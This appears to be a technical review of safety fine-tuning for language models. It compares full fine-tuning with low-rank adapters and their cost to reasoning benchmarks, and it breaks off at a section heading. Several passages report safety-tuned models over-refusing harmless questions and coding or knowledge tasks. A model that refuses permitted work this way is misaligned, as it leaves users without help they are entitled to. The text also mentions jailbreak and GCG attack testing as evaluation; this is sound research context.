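# Safety fine-tuning with selected layers and gated low-rank adapters, and its cost to reasoning ability

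## What safety fine-tuning changes in a model, and how its costs are measured

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. It usually comes after the model has learned to follow instructions and solve problems, and it can lower the model's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or, in some papers, the alignment tax. One family of methods is designed to avoid this loss by leaving the weights of the original model, the backbone, unchanged and training a small add-on for safety. The add-on may sit in only a few of the model's layers, and in some designs a learned gate switches it on only for requests that look harmful.

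### Layers, weights and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers in turn, according to the technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the hidden state. This design is called a transformer.

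Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers, called weights, that turns one vector into another by making each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. A Llama layer has seven of these matrices. Four are used for attention, the step that adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's hidden state. The query projection turns the current token's hidden state into a query, the key projection turns each earlier token's hidden state into a key, and the match between query and key determines how much that earlier token counts. The value projection computes what each earlier token contributes, and the output projection converts the mixture of these contributions into a correction to the hidden state. The other three matrices form a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After the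 last layer, another matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token from those probabilities.

### How training on refusals changes the weights

The training data for safety fine-tuning, in its simplest form, are pairs of a harmful request and the refusal that the model should give. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the model assigns to each token of the refusal, given the request and the refusal's earlier tokens. Full fine-tuning, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it, looks for the weights that make those tokens as probable as possible:

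$$\max_{\Phi}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t}\ \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\Phi$ is all the model's weights, $x$ is the request, $y$ is the refusal and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise this sum. The program changes each weight slightly in that direction, then continues with the next examples.

Safety fine-tuning datasets can be small. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models with five passes over 1,000 examples. These models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so each example in the DirectRefusal dataset has a short, fixed piece of reasoning between the harmful question and the refusal.

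Nothing in the objective mentions mathematics. But the model has only one set of weights, and the query projection that shifts until a question about bombs leads to a refusal is the same one that processes a word problem about train tickets. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, work out what this costs in a single training step. They compare a step on safety and reasoning data together with the same step on the reasoning data alone. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss, where a loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce. For a step of size $\eta$, including the safety part lowers reasoning performance by approximately

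$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive or zero, the safety step does not raise the reasoning loss, to a first approximation, and may lower it. If the sum is negative, the two gradients conflict, and the reasoning loss grows in proportion to the step size. The formula omits terms of order $\eta^2$ and covers only one step, so it cannot be used to predict the damage at the end of a training run. It does show that the damage comes from safety updates that move weights against the direction in which reasoning training would move them.

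Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient before each training step. A low-rank adapter instead limits the rank of the weight update.

### The low-rank adapter

Hu and colleagues devised low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to save memory. With full fine-tuning, every new task for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed its own complete copy of the model. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training changes:

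$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

- $W$ is the frozen matrix. It takes in $k$ numbers and puts out $d$ numbers, so it has $d$ rows and $k$ columns.
- $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. It compresses the $k$ incoming numbers to $r$ numbers.
- $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. It expands those $r$ numbers to $d$ numbers.
- $r$ is the rank, much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Whatever the input, the update can shift the output in at most $r$ independent directions.
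- $\alpha$ is a constant that the experimenter picks. Dividing it by $r$ reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes.
- $W'$ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses.

Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the backbone when training begins.

For each matrix, the number of trainable parameters is the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and the number of outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). The table applies this formula to the query and value projections of Llama-3-8B at rank 8, using the matrix sizes listed in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024). The value projection is smaller because Llama 3 computes 32 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys and values.

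| Matrix | Inputs and outputs | Weights in the matrix | Adapter parameters at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 4,096 and 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 8(4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 |
| Value projection | 4,096 and 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 8(4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 |
| Both, one layer | | 20,971,520 | 106,496 |
| Both, 32 layers | | 671,088,640 | 3,407,872 |

Full fine-tuning can change all 8.03 billion parameters of the same model, while this adapter trains about 0.04% as many. An adapter's size depends on which matrices it is applied to as well as its rank. *Turbo Connection* (2026) puts adapters on all seven matrices of each layer in a Llama model of the same dimensions and counts 81,920 parameters per layer for each unit of rank. At rank 8, that is about 21 million parameters across all layers, six times the figure in the table.

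The share of parameters in an adapter, such as 0.04%, does not measure how much the adapter changes the model's behavior. The rank limits the number of directions in which an update can go, but not how far it goes. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. A standard adapter also acts on every input at full strength. A developer can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ into $W$, which leaves an ordinary matrix that runs at the original speed, and subtract it later to recover $W$. "Frozen" therefore describes the backbone's stored weights, and the adapted model's answers to arithmetic questions can still change.

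### What counts as a safety tax

The older term is alignment tax, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and others in 2021 on aligned models that were weaker than their unaligned versions. Huang and colleagues introduced "safety tax" for reasoning models, after full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal had roughly halved one model's average accuracy. Sun and colleagues turn the idea into a formula:

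$$T = \max\big(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\ 0\big)$$

The safety tax is $\max(0, J(\theta_0) - J(\theta))$, where $\theta_0$ is the model's weights before safety training, $\theta$ is its weights afterward, and $J$ is its average score on harmless reasoning problems. If the score falls from 75 to 70, the tax is 5 points, and if it rises, the tax is zero.

Cutting $T$ off at zero biases it upward, because test scores vary randomly from run to run and the formula counts random drops but sets random gains to zero. A method that does no harm will therefore still show a small positive tax when $T$ is averaged over many tests. The signed difference in scores is safer to compare.

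Other definitions are broader. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes any loss of general performance, such as in code completion or understanding conversations. *CLEAR* (2026), which proposes a gated safety adapter, uses "alignment tax" for the whole tension between safety and usefulness, including unnecessary refusals. A claim to have removed the safety tax can therefore mean quite different things, so it helps to consider the possible effects separately.

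After safety fine-tuning, a model may attempt a problem that it could solve before and get it wrong. Most people have this effect in mind when they discuss lost reasoning ability, and the usual evidence for it is a fall in test accuracy.

Over-refusal is when a model refuses harmless questions, often because they resemble harmful ones. It leaves the model's knowledge intact, but a refusal earns no credit on a mathematics test, so the accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from real mistakes. Evaluators can separate the two by counting the refusals among the failed answers.

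**Shorter or altered reasoning.** A model trained on a thousand examples of brief, fixed reasoning may reason briefly about problems that need long working. If the final answer is still correct, accuracy scores will not show the change. Evidence on how long the reasoning in safety data should be is mixed. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning, reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal but left many more harmful answers. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave the better balance.

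Fine-tuning an already safe model for another task can make it less safe, which is the reverse of the safety tax. To limit this loss, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) projects the task adapter's updates in selected layers onto a subspace derived from the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed module, computed from about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, that keeps the task update away from the features that the model's refusals depend on.

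### Tests of capability

Five tests recur in this literature.

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- **MMLU** asks multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, so it tests knowledge more than long reasoning.
- **AIME** is an American competition exam for strong secondary-school students, in which every answer is a whole number. Researchers label the year's edition, as in AIME24.
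- **GPQA** asks multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at graduate level. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, on which specialists score about 65% in their own field, according to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*.
- **HumanEval** gives the model a description of a short Python function and runs tests on the code that it writes.

Small score differences are harder to interpret on tests with few questions. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points, and a 10-point drop in a single run means three fewer correct answers. Each question on GPQA Diamond counts for half a point.

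Frontier models have come close to the ceiling on all five. A test is saturated when the best models' scores have reached a ceiling and no longer differ by a statistically meaningful amount, a definition from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates. MMLU is the clearest case. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models score above 90 and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score, though it adds that developers can have other reasons for leaving a score out. For GSM8K, AI Accelerator Institute's *the benchmark gap explained* reports 99% in early 2026. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks* lists HumanEval as saturated, based on the annual AI Index for 2025.

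There is less evidence on the two harder tests, and it comes from leaderboards. CodeSOTA's table for April 2026 lists five models scoring between 90% and 92% on GPQA Diamond. The closest available figure for AIME is 96% on a mock version of the exam, from a table on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data.

Smaller open models still score well below the maximum on the harder tests. The 32-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used by default scored 40% on AIME24 and 59% on GPQA before any safety training. Even a saturated test can detect a large loss, since a model's score can fall from 99% as well as from 59%. But it can miss damage to abilities that its questions do not need. A frontier model could lose some of its skill at research-level mathematics and still answer nearly every question in GSM8K.

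### Tests of safety

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests. Experimenters give these to the model, sometimes inside a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals), and a judge decides whether each answer complies. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully. StrongREJECT also uses forbidden questions, but its grader scores how specific and convincing the help is, so an answer that agrees to help but offers nothing usable scores low.

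A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both. XSTest is designed to detect this by including harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside unsafe ones. *CLEAR* reports over-refusal on the safe prompts separately from refusal on the unsafe prompts.

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the judges differ. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Huang and colleagues use a moderation model to classify the answers to 1,000 prompts, and call their measure a harmful score. A rambling answer with no harmful content could count as a successful attack under the phrase list but not under the moderation model. Sun and colleagues point out that a reasoning model may refuse in its final answer after giving harmful details in its chain of reasoning,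 so a judge that checks only the answer will record the response as safe.

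## Full fine-tuning compared with one low-rank adapter that is always on

Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax of full fine-tuning on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B (their default), LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. All three descend from Qwen-32B-Instruct and differ in their reasoning training. For safety training, the researchers used DirectRefusal, in which the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", and 1,000 examples from SafeChain, in which the reasoning is long and specific to the request.

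The table gives the scores for s1.1-32B in percent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A lower harmful score means a safer model.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
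| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers on this test but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. This left the model less accurate than Qwen-32B-Instruct, so it lost more than its reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left the harmful score at almost twice that of Qwen-32B-Instruct. For DirectRefusal, MATH500 gives firmer evidence than AIME24, which has only 30 problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, a difference of 214 problems.

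On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain's effect varied more. It lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point and reduced its harmful score from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the accuracy loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what this model would write anyway. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points, but the harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, which does not fit well with a trade-off between safety and accuracy.

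These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Huang and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, would harm reasoning as much. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the safety stage of R1, and Sun and colleagues apply it after a supervised warm-up. Another way to limit the damage is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning and train the rest. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* attributes this method, called RPSA, to Chen and others.

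### The same refusals in a rank-one adapter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but trained an always-on adapter with it. They worked with three smaller reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from R1: two based on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one based on Llama, with 8 billion. For each model they compared two kinds of training:

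- Full fine-tuning ran for five passes over the data.
- Adapter training ran for ten passes. The adapter had rank 1 and $\alpha = 16$, and it covered the three feed-forward matrices of each layer but none of the attention matrices. On the Llama model, that comes to about 1.8 million trainable parameters, or 0.02% of the total.

The researchers saved and tested the model after every pass. To measure safety, they gave it 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The paper's text defines the safety score as the share of harmful answers, but in its plots a higher score means a safer model. To measure reasoning, they sampled eight answers to every question in AIME24, GPQA and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and averaged the accuracy.

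Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The rank-one adapter made them nearly as safe and preserved most of their accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, the best adapter checkpoints scored higher than the original model on every test, but their safety scores were about 0.03 below those from full fine-tuning. At 14 billion, safety was comparable, but accuracy fell slightly on all tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman point to remaining gaps on AIME and the stricter versions of the two coding tests. They report these scores only in plots, so the exact losses are not available.

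The scores of the best checkpoints may be partly luck. Eight answers to each AIME24 question make only 240 answers, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 3 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look up to 5 points better than it was. A small gain over the original model is therefore weak evidence that safety training improved its mathematics. Chance can't explain a loss like the one Huang and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning.

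Both kinds of training also used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A lower rate might have made full fine-tuning less destructive. The two recipes differ in rank, in the matrices they change and in the number of passes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank.

Some of the coding accuracy that the fully fine-tuned models lose is due to over-refusal, and starting their answers differently recovers that part. EvalPlus, the standard test program, begins the model's answer for it with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it pushed the fully fine-tuned models into writing code when they would otherwise often have refused, and made the original reasoning models skip their reasoning. They suspect that this explains why SafeChain reported coding gains after safety training.

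### Why one direction may be enough

The explanation that Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose starts from earlier findings, by Arditi and others, that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. If so, a safety update has little to do. It must detect that a request is harmful and push the hidden state toward refusal. With a rank-one adapter, the matrices $A$ and $B$ shrink to a single row $a$ and a single column $b$, and the adapter adds the following to a matrix's output for input $x$:

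$$\Delta W x = \alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The adapter adds $b$ to the output in proportion to the inner product $a \cdot x$, which measures how far the input $x$ points along $a$. If training finds an $a$ along which harmful requests have large components and arithmetic problems have almost none, the adapter still acts on every token but adds very little to the hidden states of an arithmetic problem. However, training on DirectRefusal does not penalize an $a$ along which arithmetic problems have large components, because the dataset contains no arithmetic problems.

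Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in thousands of directions at once. To see how many it really uses, Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and computed the stable rank of the difference. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called a singular value. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\sigma_i$ the $i$-th, then

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

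Ordinary rank counts all nonzero singular values equally, while stable rank gives small ones little weight. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of 1.03. If all four values were equal, the stable rank would be 4. Full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that most of the directions in these updates are unnecessary for refusing and interfere with the weights that reasoning depends on.

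They tested this by varying the adapter's rank on the 14-billion-parameter model. Reasoning accuracy generally declined as the rank rose, although the difference between ranks 1 and 8 was minor. Rank 64 did noticeably worse on GPQA. Those results fit the conjecture, but the safety scores are harder to explain. They fell between ranks 4 and 64, then rose again with full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimize. The scaling factor $\alpha/r$ may also play a part: if $\alpha$ stayed at 16 for every rank, the factor dropped from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, so the experiment changed the adapter's scale as well as its rank. (Their other tests, of where to put the adapter, favored the middle layers and one of the three feed-forward matrices.)

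A second piece of evidence concerns the direction of the update. Two updates of equal rank can do very different damage if one of them lies along the directions that the original weights use most. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this overlap with a matrix version of the cosine between two vectors:

$$\frac{\lVert W^\top \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert}$$

The overlap with the original weights was smaller for adapters than for full fine-tuning in most matrices, but sometimes only slightly. One test of whether this overlap matters was to remove from a trained adapter everything that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This weakened the refusals, so what was left of the adapter was scaled up. The balance of safety and accuracy improved on AIME and GPQA but got slightly worse on the stricter HumanEval. Overlap may partly explain the remaining losses,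 but if it were the main cause, removing it should have helped more consistently.

### A linear model of the damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a version of their explanation for linear regression, where a single weight matrix $W$ predicts an output from an input. Each task has its own set of input directions that carry a signal of strength $s$. All other directions carry only weak noise of strength $\sigma$. The matrix $\Theta$ gives the right answer for the signal. The expected error of $W$ on the task is

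$$L(W) = s^2 \lVert P(W - \Theta)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert P^{\perp} W\rVert^2$$

$P$ keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal directions, $P^{\perp}$ keeps the rest, and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The first term is the error on the signal, and the second is the noise that passes through the weights.

The model starts with the exact solution to an old task, which stands for reasoning, and then trains on a new one, which stands for refusal. The two tasks use perpendicular signal directions. A matrix of zeros would have an error of $C$ on either task.

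On refusal data, the old weights contribute only a little noise. Full fine-tuning can reduce the error further by deleting them, and the best solution to the new task does so. The error on the old task then rises to at least $C$, and the old ability is lost. This happens even though the two tasks use separate directions, because keeping the old weights does not lower the error on the new data.

An adapter of rank $r$ has only $r$ directions to spend. Suppose that refusal needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them. If the refusal signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the best use of the adapter is to learn refusal first. Only the surplus, $r - r_{\text{new}}$, goes to deleting old weights, starting with the strongest. With weak noise, the resulting error on the old task is at most about

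$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

The quantity $d_{\text{old}}$ is the intrinsic dimension of the old ability, which is the same ratio as the stable rank but computed for the matrix $\Theta$ that solves the old task. Damage therefore grows with the surplus rank and shrinks as the old ability spreads over more directions.

Suppose refusal needs one direction and the old ability uses either 100 or 10 directions of equal strength. The intrinsic dimension is then 100 or 10, and the share of the old ability lost, ignoring small noise terms, is as follows.

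| Update | Surplus rank | Loss with 100 old directions | Loss with 10 old directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rank 8 | 7 | 7% | 70% |
| Rank 64 | 63 | 63% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | not limited | 100% | 100% |

The old ability is more fragile when its singular values are unequal. If they are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the intrinsic dimension is 12/9, or about 1.3, and a single surplus rank destroys 75% of the ability. Too little rank is also a problem, because if refusal has an intrinsic dimension of 4, a rank-one adapter leaves at least three quarters of the refusal error in place.

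The column for 100 directions resembles the experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, where ranks from 1 to 8 did little harm and rank 64 did more. But the theory assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it can't show whether refusal and reasoning share directions in a real model. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and the five passes in the experiments may stop well before that. Finally, $d_{\text{old}}$ is hard to estimate in advance because a transformer has no single matrix $\Theta$ for mathematics.

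Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA was no longer effective on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Their theory allows for such a failure if the model's abilities have a low intrinsic dimension, so that each surplus rank does more damage, or if the new task needs more rank than the adapter has. If instruction tuning itself is the cause, the good results would apply only to reasoning models.

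### Results on instruction-tuned models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested adapters on three larger instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, using either ordinary training on refusals or direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a safe response relative to a harmful response to the same request.

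Full fine-tuning was also tested with 12,000 general-purpose examples added to the safety data, which is the usual remedy for lost abilities. The adapters were trained only on the safety data. In the table, the attack success rate is for the WildJailbreak test, and all scores are in percent.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
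| Refusals, full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Refusals, full, with general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| Refusals, adapter | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 15.95 | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.55 |
| DPO, full, with general data | 29.95 | 70.50 | 69.2 | 82.56 |
| DPO, adapter | 29.40 | 70.20 | 71.6 | 81.52 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
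| Refusals, full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Refusals, full, with general data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| Refusals, adapter | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 6.45 | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 |
| DPO, full, with general data | 21.15 | 54.98 | 47.4 | 64.51 |
| DPO, adapter | 11.15 | 54.40 | 46.2 | 67.79 |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
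| Refusals, full, safety data only | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| Refusals, full, with general data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| Refusals, adapter | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 21.70 |
| DPO, full, with general data | 37.20 | 53.04 | 11.4 | 38.65 |
| DPO, adapter | 40.00 | 55.12 | 11.8 | 38.49 |

The adapter trained on refusals had the best overall balance of safety and ability on Qwen and Llama. On Qwen, it was safer than full fine-tuning on a mix of safety and general data and scored almost 9 points higher on MATH-500. On Mistral, it was much safer than the same mixed-data baseline but scored 2 points lower on both MMLU and MATH-500, and its MMLU score was 3.5 points below the original model's. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone reduced the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero on all three models, while the adapter left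 it at 7 to 8% on Qwen and Mistral. With DPO, the adapter's safety gains were modest, and 40% of attacks on Mistral still succeeded.

Lost knowledge can't fully explain the collapse of MMLU scores on Llama and Mistral. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. A score of 9%, or 0.16%, means that the model mostly did not give a usable answer. Mou and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. For refusal training, the HumanEval results also point to over-refusal, since the coding scores barely moved. Much of the measured drop on these models therefore comes from over-refusal. The adapters avoid most of it, but that is different from protecting the ability to reason.

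Mou and colleagues found that adding general data did not remove the trade-off between safety and ability. In separate tests on Qwen and Llama, they varied the amount of general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. Larger amounts preserved more ability but left the models less safe, and changing the source of the data had a similar effect. With an adapter, the developer does not have to search for the right mixture.

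The researchers also trained the adapters on new attacks in stages, dividing 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and adding one group per round. After three rounds, the attack success rate on Llama had fallen from 18.3% to 1.5%, and MMLU had dropped by less than a point. Full fine-tuning with DPO on the same groups ended with an attack success rate of 8.65% and lost almost 10 points of MMLU. The adapter was trained on refusals and the full model with DPO, so this test does not separate the effect of the adapter from that of the training method.

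Mou and colleagues, much like Xue and Mirzasoleiman, attribute the adapter's advantage to the geometry of the update. For each weight matrix, they took the eight input directions to which the original weights respond most strongly and the eight to which the update responds most strongly. The largest inner product between a direction from the first set and one from the second was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that the adapter puts safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the original weights' main directions, where it doesn't disturb existing abilities.

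The figure for adapters is less informative than it looks, because random directions would give about the same result. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the largest among the many thousands of pairs in a whole model would be around 0.06. In standard LoRA, the input directions come from the matrix $A$, which starts at random values, so an adapter would have a low overlap before it learned anything about safety. But training must also affect the overlap, because adapters trained on finance and coding data had higher overlaps than the safety adapter and did more damage to general abilities.

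They also compared each trained model's hidden states with the original's on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts, which gives more direct evidence. Overall, adapters trained on refusals shifted the hidden states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, as a safety update should. The adapter's weight updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, so smaller weight changes do not explain this pattern.

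These results don't outright contradict the failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. All three of the models Mou and colleagues used were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning alone doesn't prevent an adapter from working. But their models were about five times as large, and their training data consisted of jailbreaks instead of plain harmful requests. Either difference could matter, and the obvious next test would be to vary only model size. The two papers disagree somewhat about rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best results at rank 1, while Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks could reduce general ability more, though they describe the effect of rank as slight.

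### Choosing the adapter's directions in advance

Standard LoRA has to learn which directions matter for safety during training. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is difficult because a model's hidden states represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for refusal overlap with those for unrelated concepts. Its method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder to look for the safety directions before training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the hidden state and often an identifiable meaning, such as privacy or legal regulation.

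SAILS works in four steps:

1. Run the model on safe and unsafe responses and record how active each feature is.
2. Compute each feature's average activity on the two sets and keep the features with the largest difference.
3. Collect the directions of those features and reduce them to a smaller set of perpendicular directions that retains most of their variation, for example 80%.
4. Use these directions, scaled down to a tenth, as the starting columns of the adapter's matrix $B$, then train the adapter.

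The columns of $B$ determine the directions in which an adapter can change a layer's output. Standard LoRA starts $B$ at zero, so its first directions depend entirely on the early training steps. SAILS starts $B$ with directions that already separate safe from unsafe responses, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training still moves $B$ away from them.

The SAILS experiments used two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all starting from the versions without instruction tuning. The safety rate in the table is the share of held-out harmful prompts for which a judge rated the model's response safe. GCG is an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a request. The capability score is the average over four tests covering science questions, common sense and reading comprehension.

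| Model | Method | Safety rate | GCG attack success | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 21.6% | 0.321 |
| | LoRA | 87.6% | 24.7% | 0.362 |
| | SAILS | 96.8% | 15.7% | 0.366 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full fine-tuning | 92.2% | 19.7% | 0.313 |
| | LoRA | 92.4% | 20.3% | 0.350 |
| | SAILS | 99.6% | 13.1% | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 92.8% | 19.2% | 0.339 |
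| | LoRA | 92.0% | 20.9% | 0.652 |
| | SAILS | 99.2% | 14.0% | 0.670 |

SAILS raised the safety rate by 7 to 9 points over standard LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters. The gain came from the new starting point, since the method is otherwise standard LoRA. Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept hidden states close to the safety directions, but adding it to the new starting point made the model slightly less safe. A further comparison that started $B$ at random perpendicular directions of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from the safety features and how much from not starting at zero.

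The paper's criticism of standard LoRA is less convincing than its results. Wang and colleagues write that LoRA consistently falls short of full fine-tuning on safety. They cite two papers for this, but Huang and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the two methods comparable. In the table above, LoRA is within 2 points of full fine-tuning on all three models. Wang and colleagues also prove that the difference between the average hidden states on safe and unsafe responses recovers only one of the $r$ safety directions, since it is a single vector. But standard LoRA doesn't use that difference, and it trains all $r$ columns of $B$.

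The capability scores are limited evidence about the safety tax. None of the four tests involves mathematics or code. The original Gemma-2-9B also scores slightly lower than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B (0.411 against 0.431), which suggests that the measure is a poor guide to ability. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the original models' scores directly with those after fine-tuning. Comparing the methods with each other is safer. On Llama, full fine-tuning scored about half as high as either adapter, even though the training data included some ordinary instructions to preserve general abilities.

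The safety rate of SAILS also depends on which layers have the adapter. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 96.8% with the adapter in four layers spread through the network and 92.4% with it in all 26 layers. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to layers whose features carry little information about safety and add noise to the starting directions.

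## Finding the layers to train

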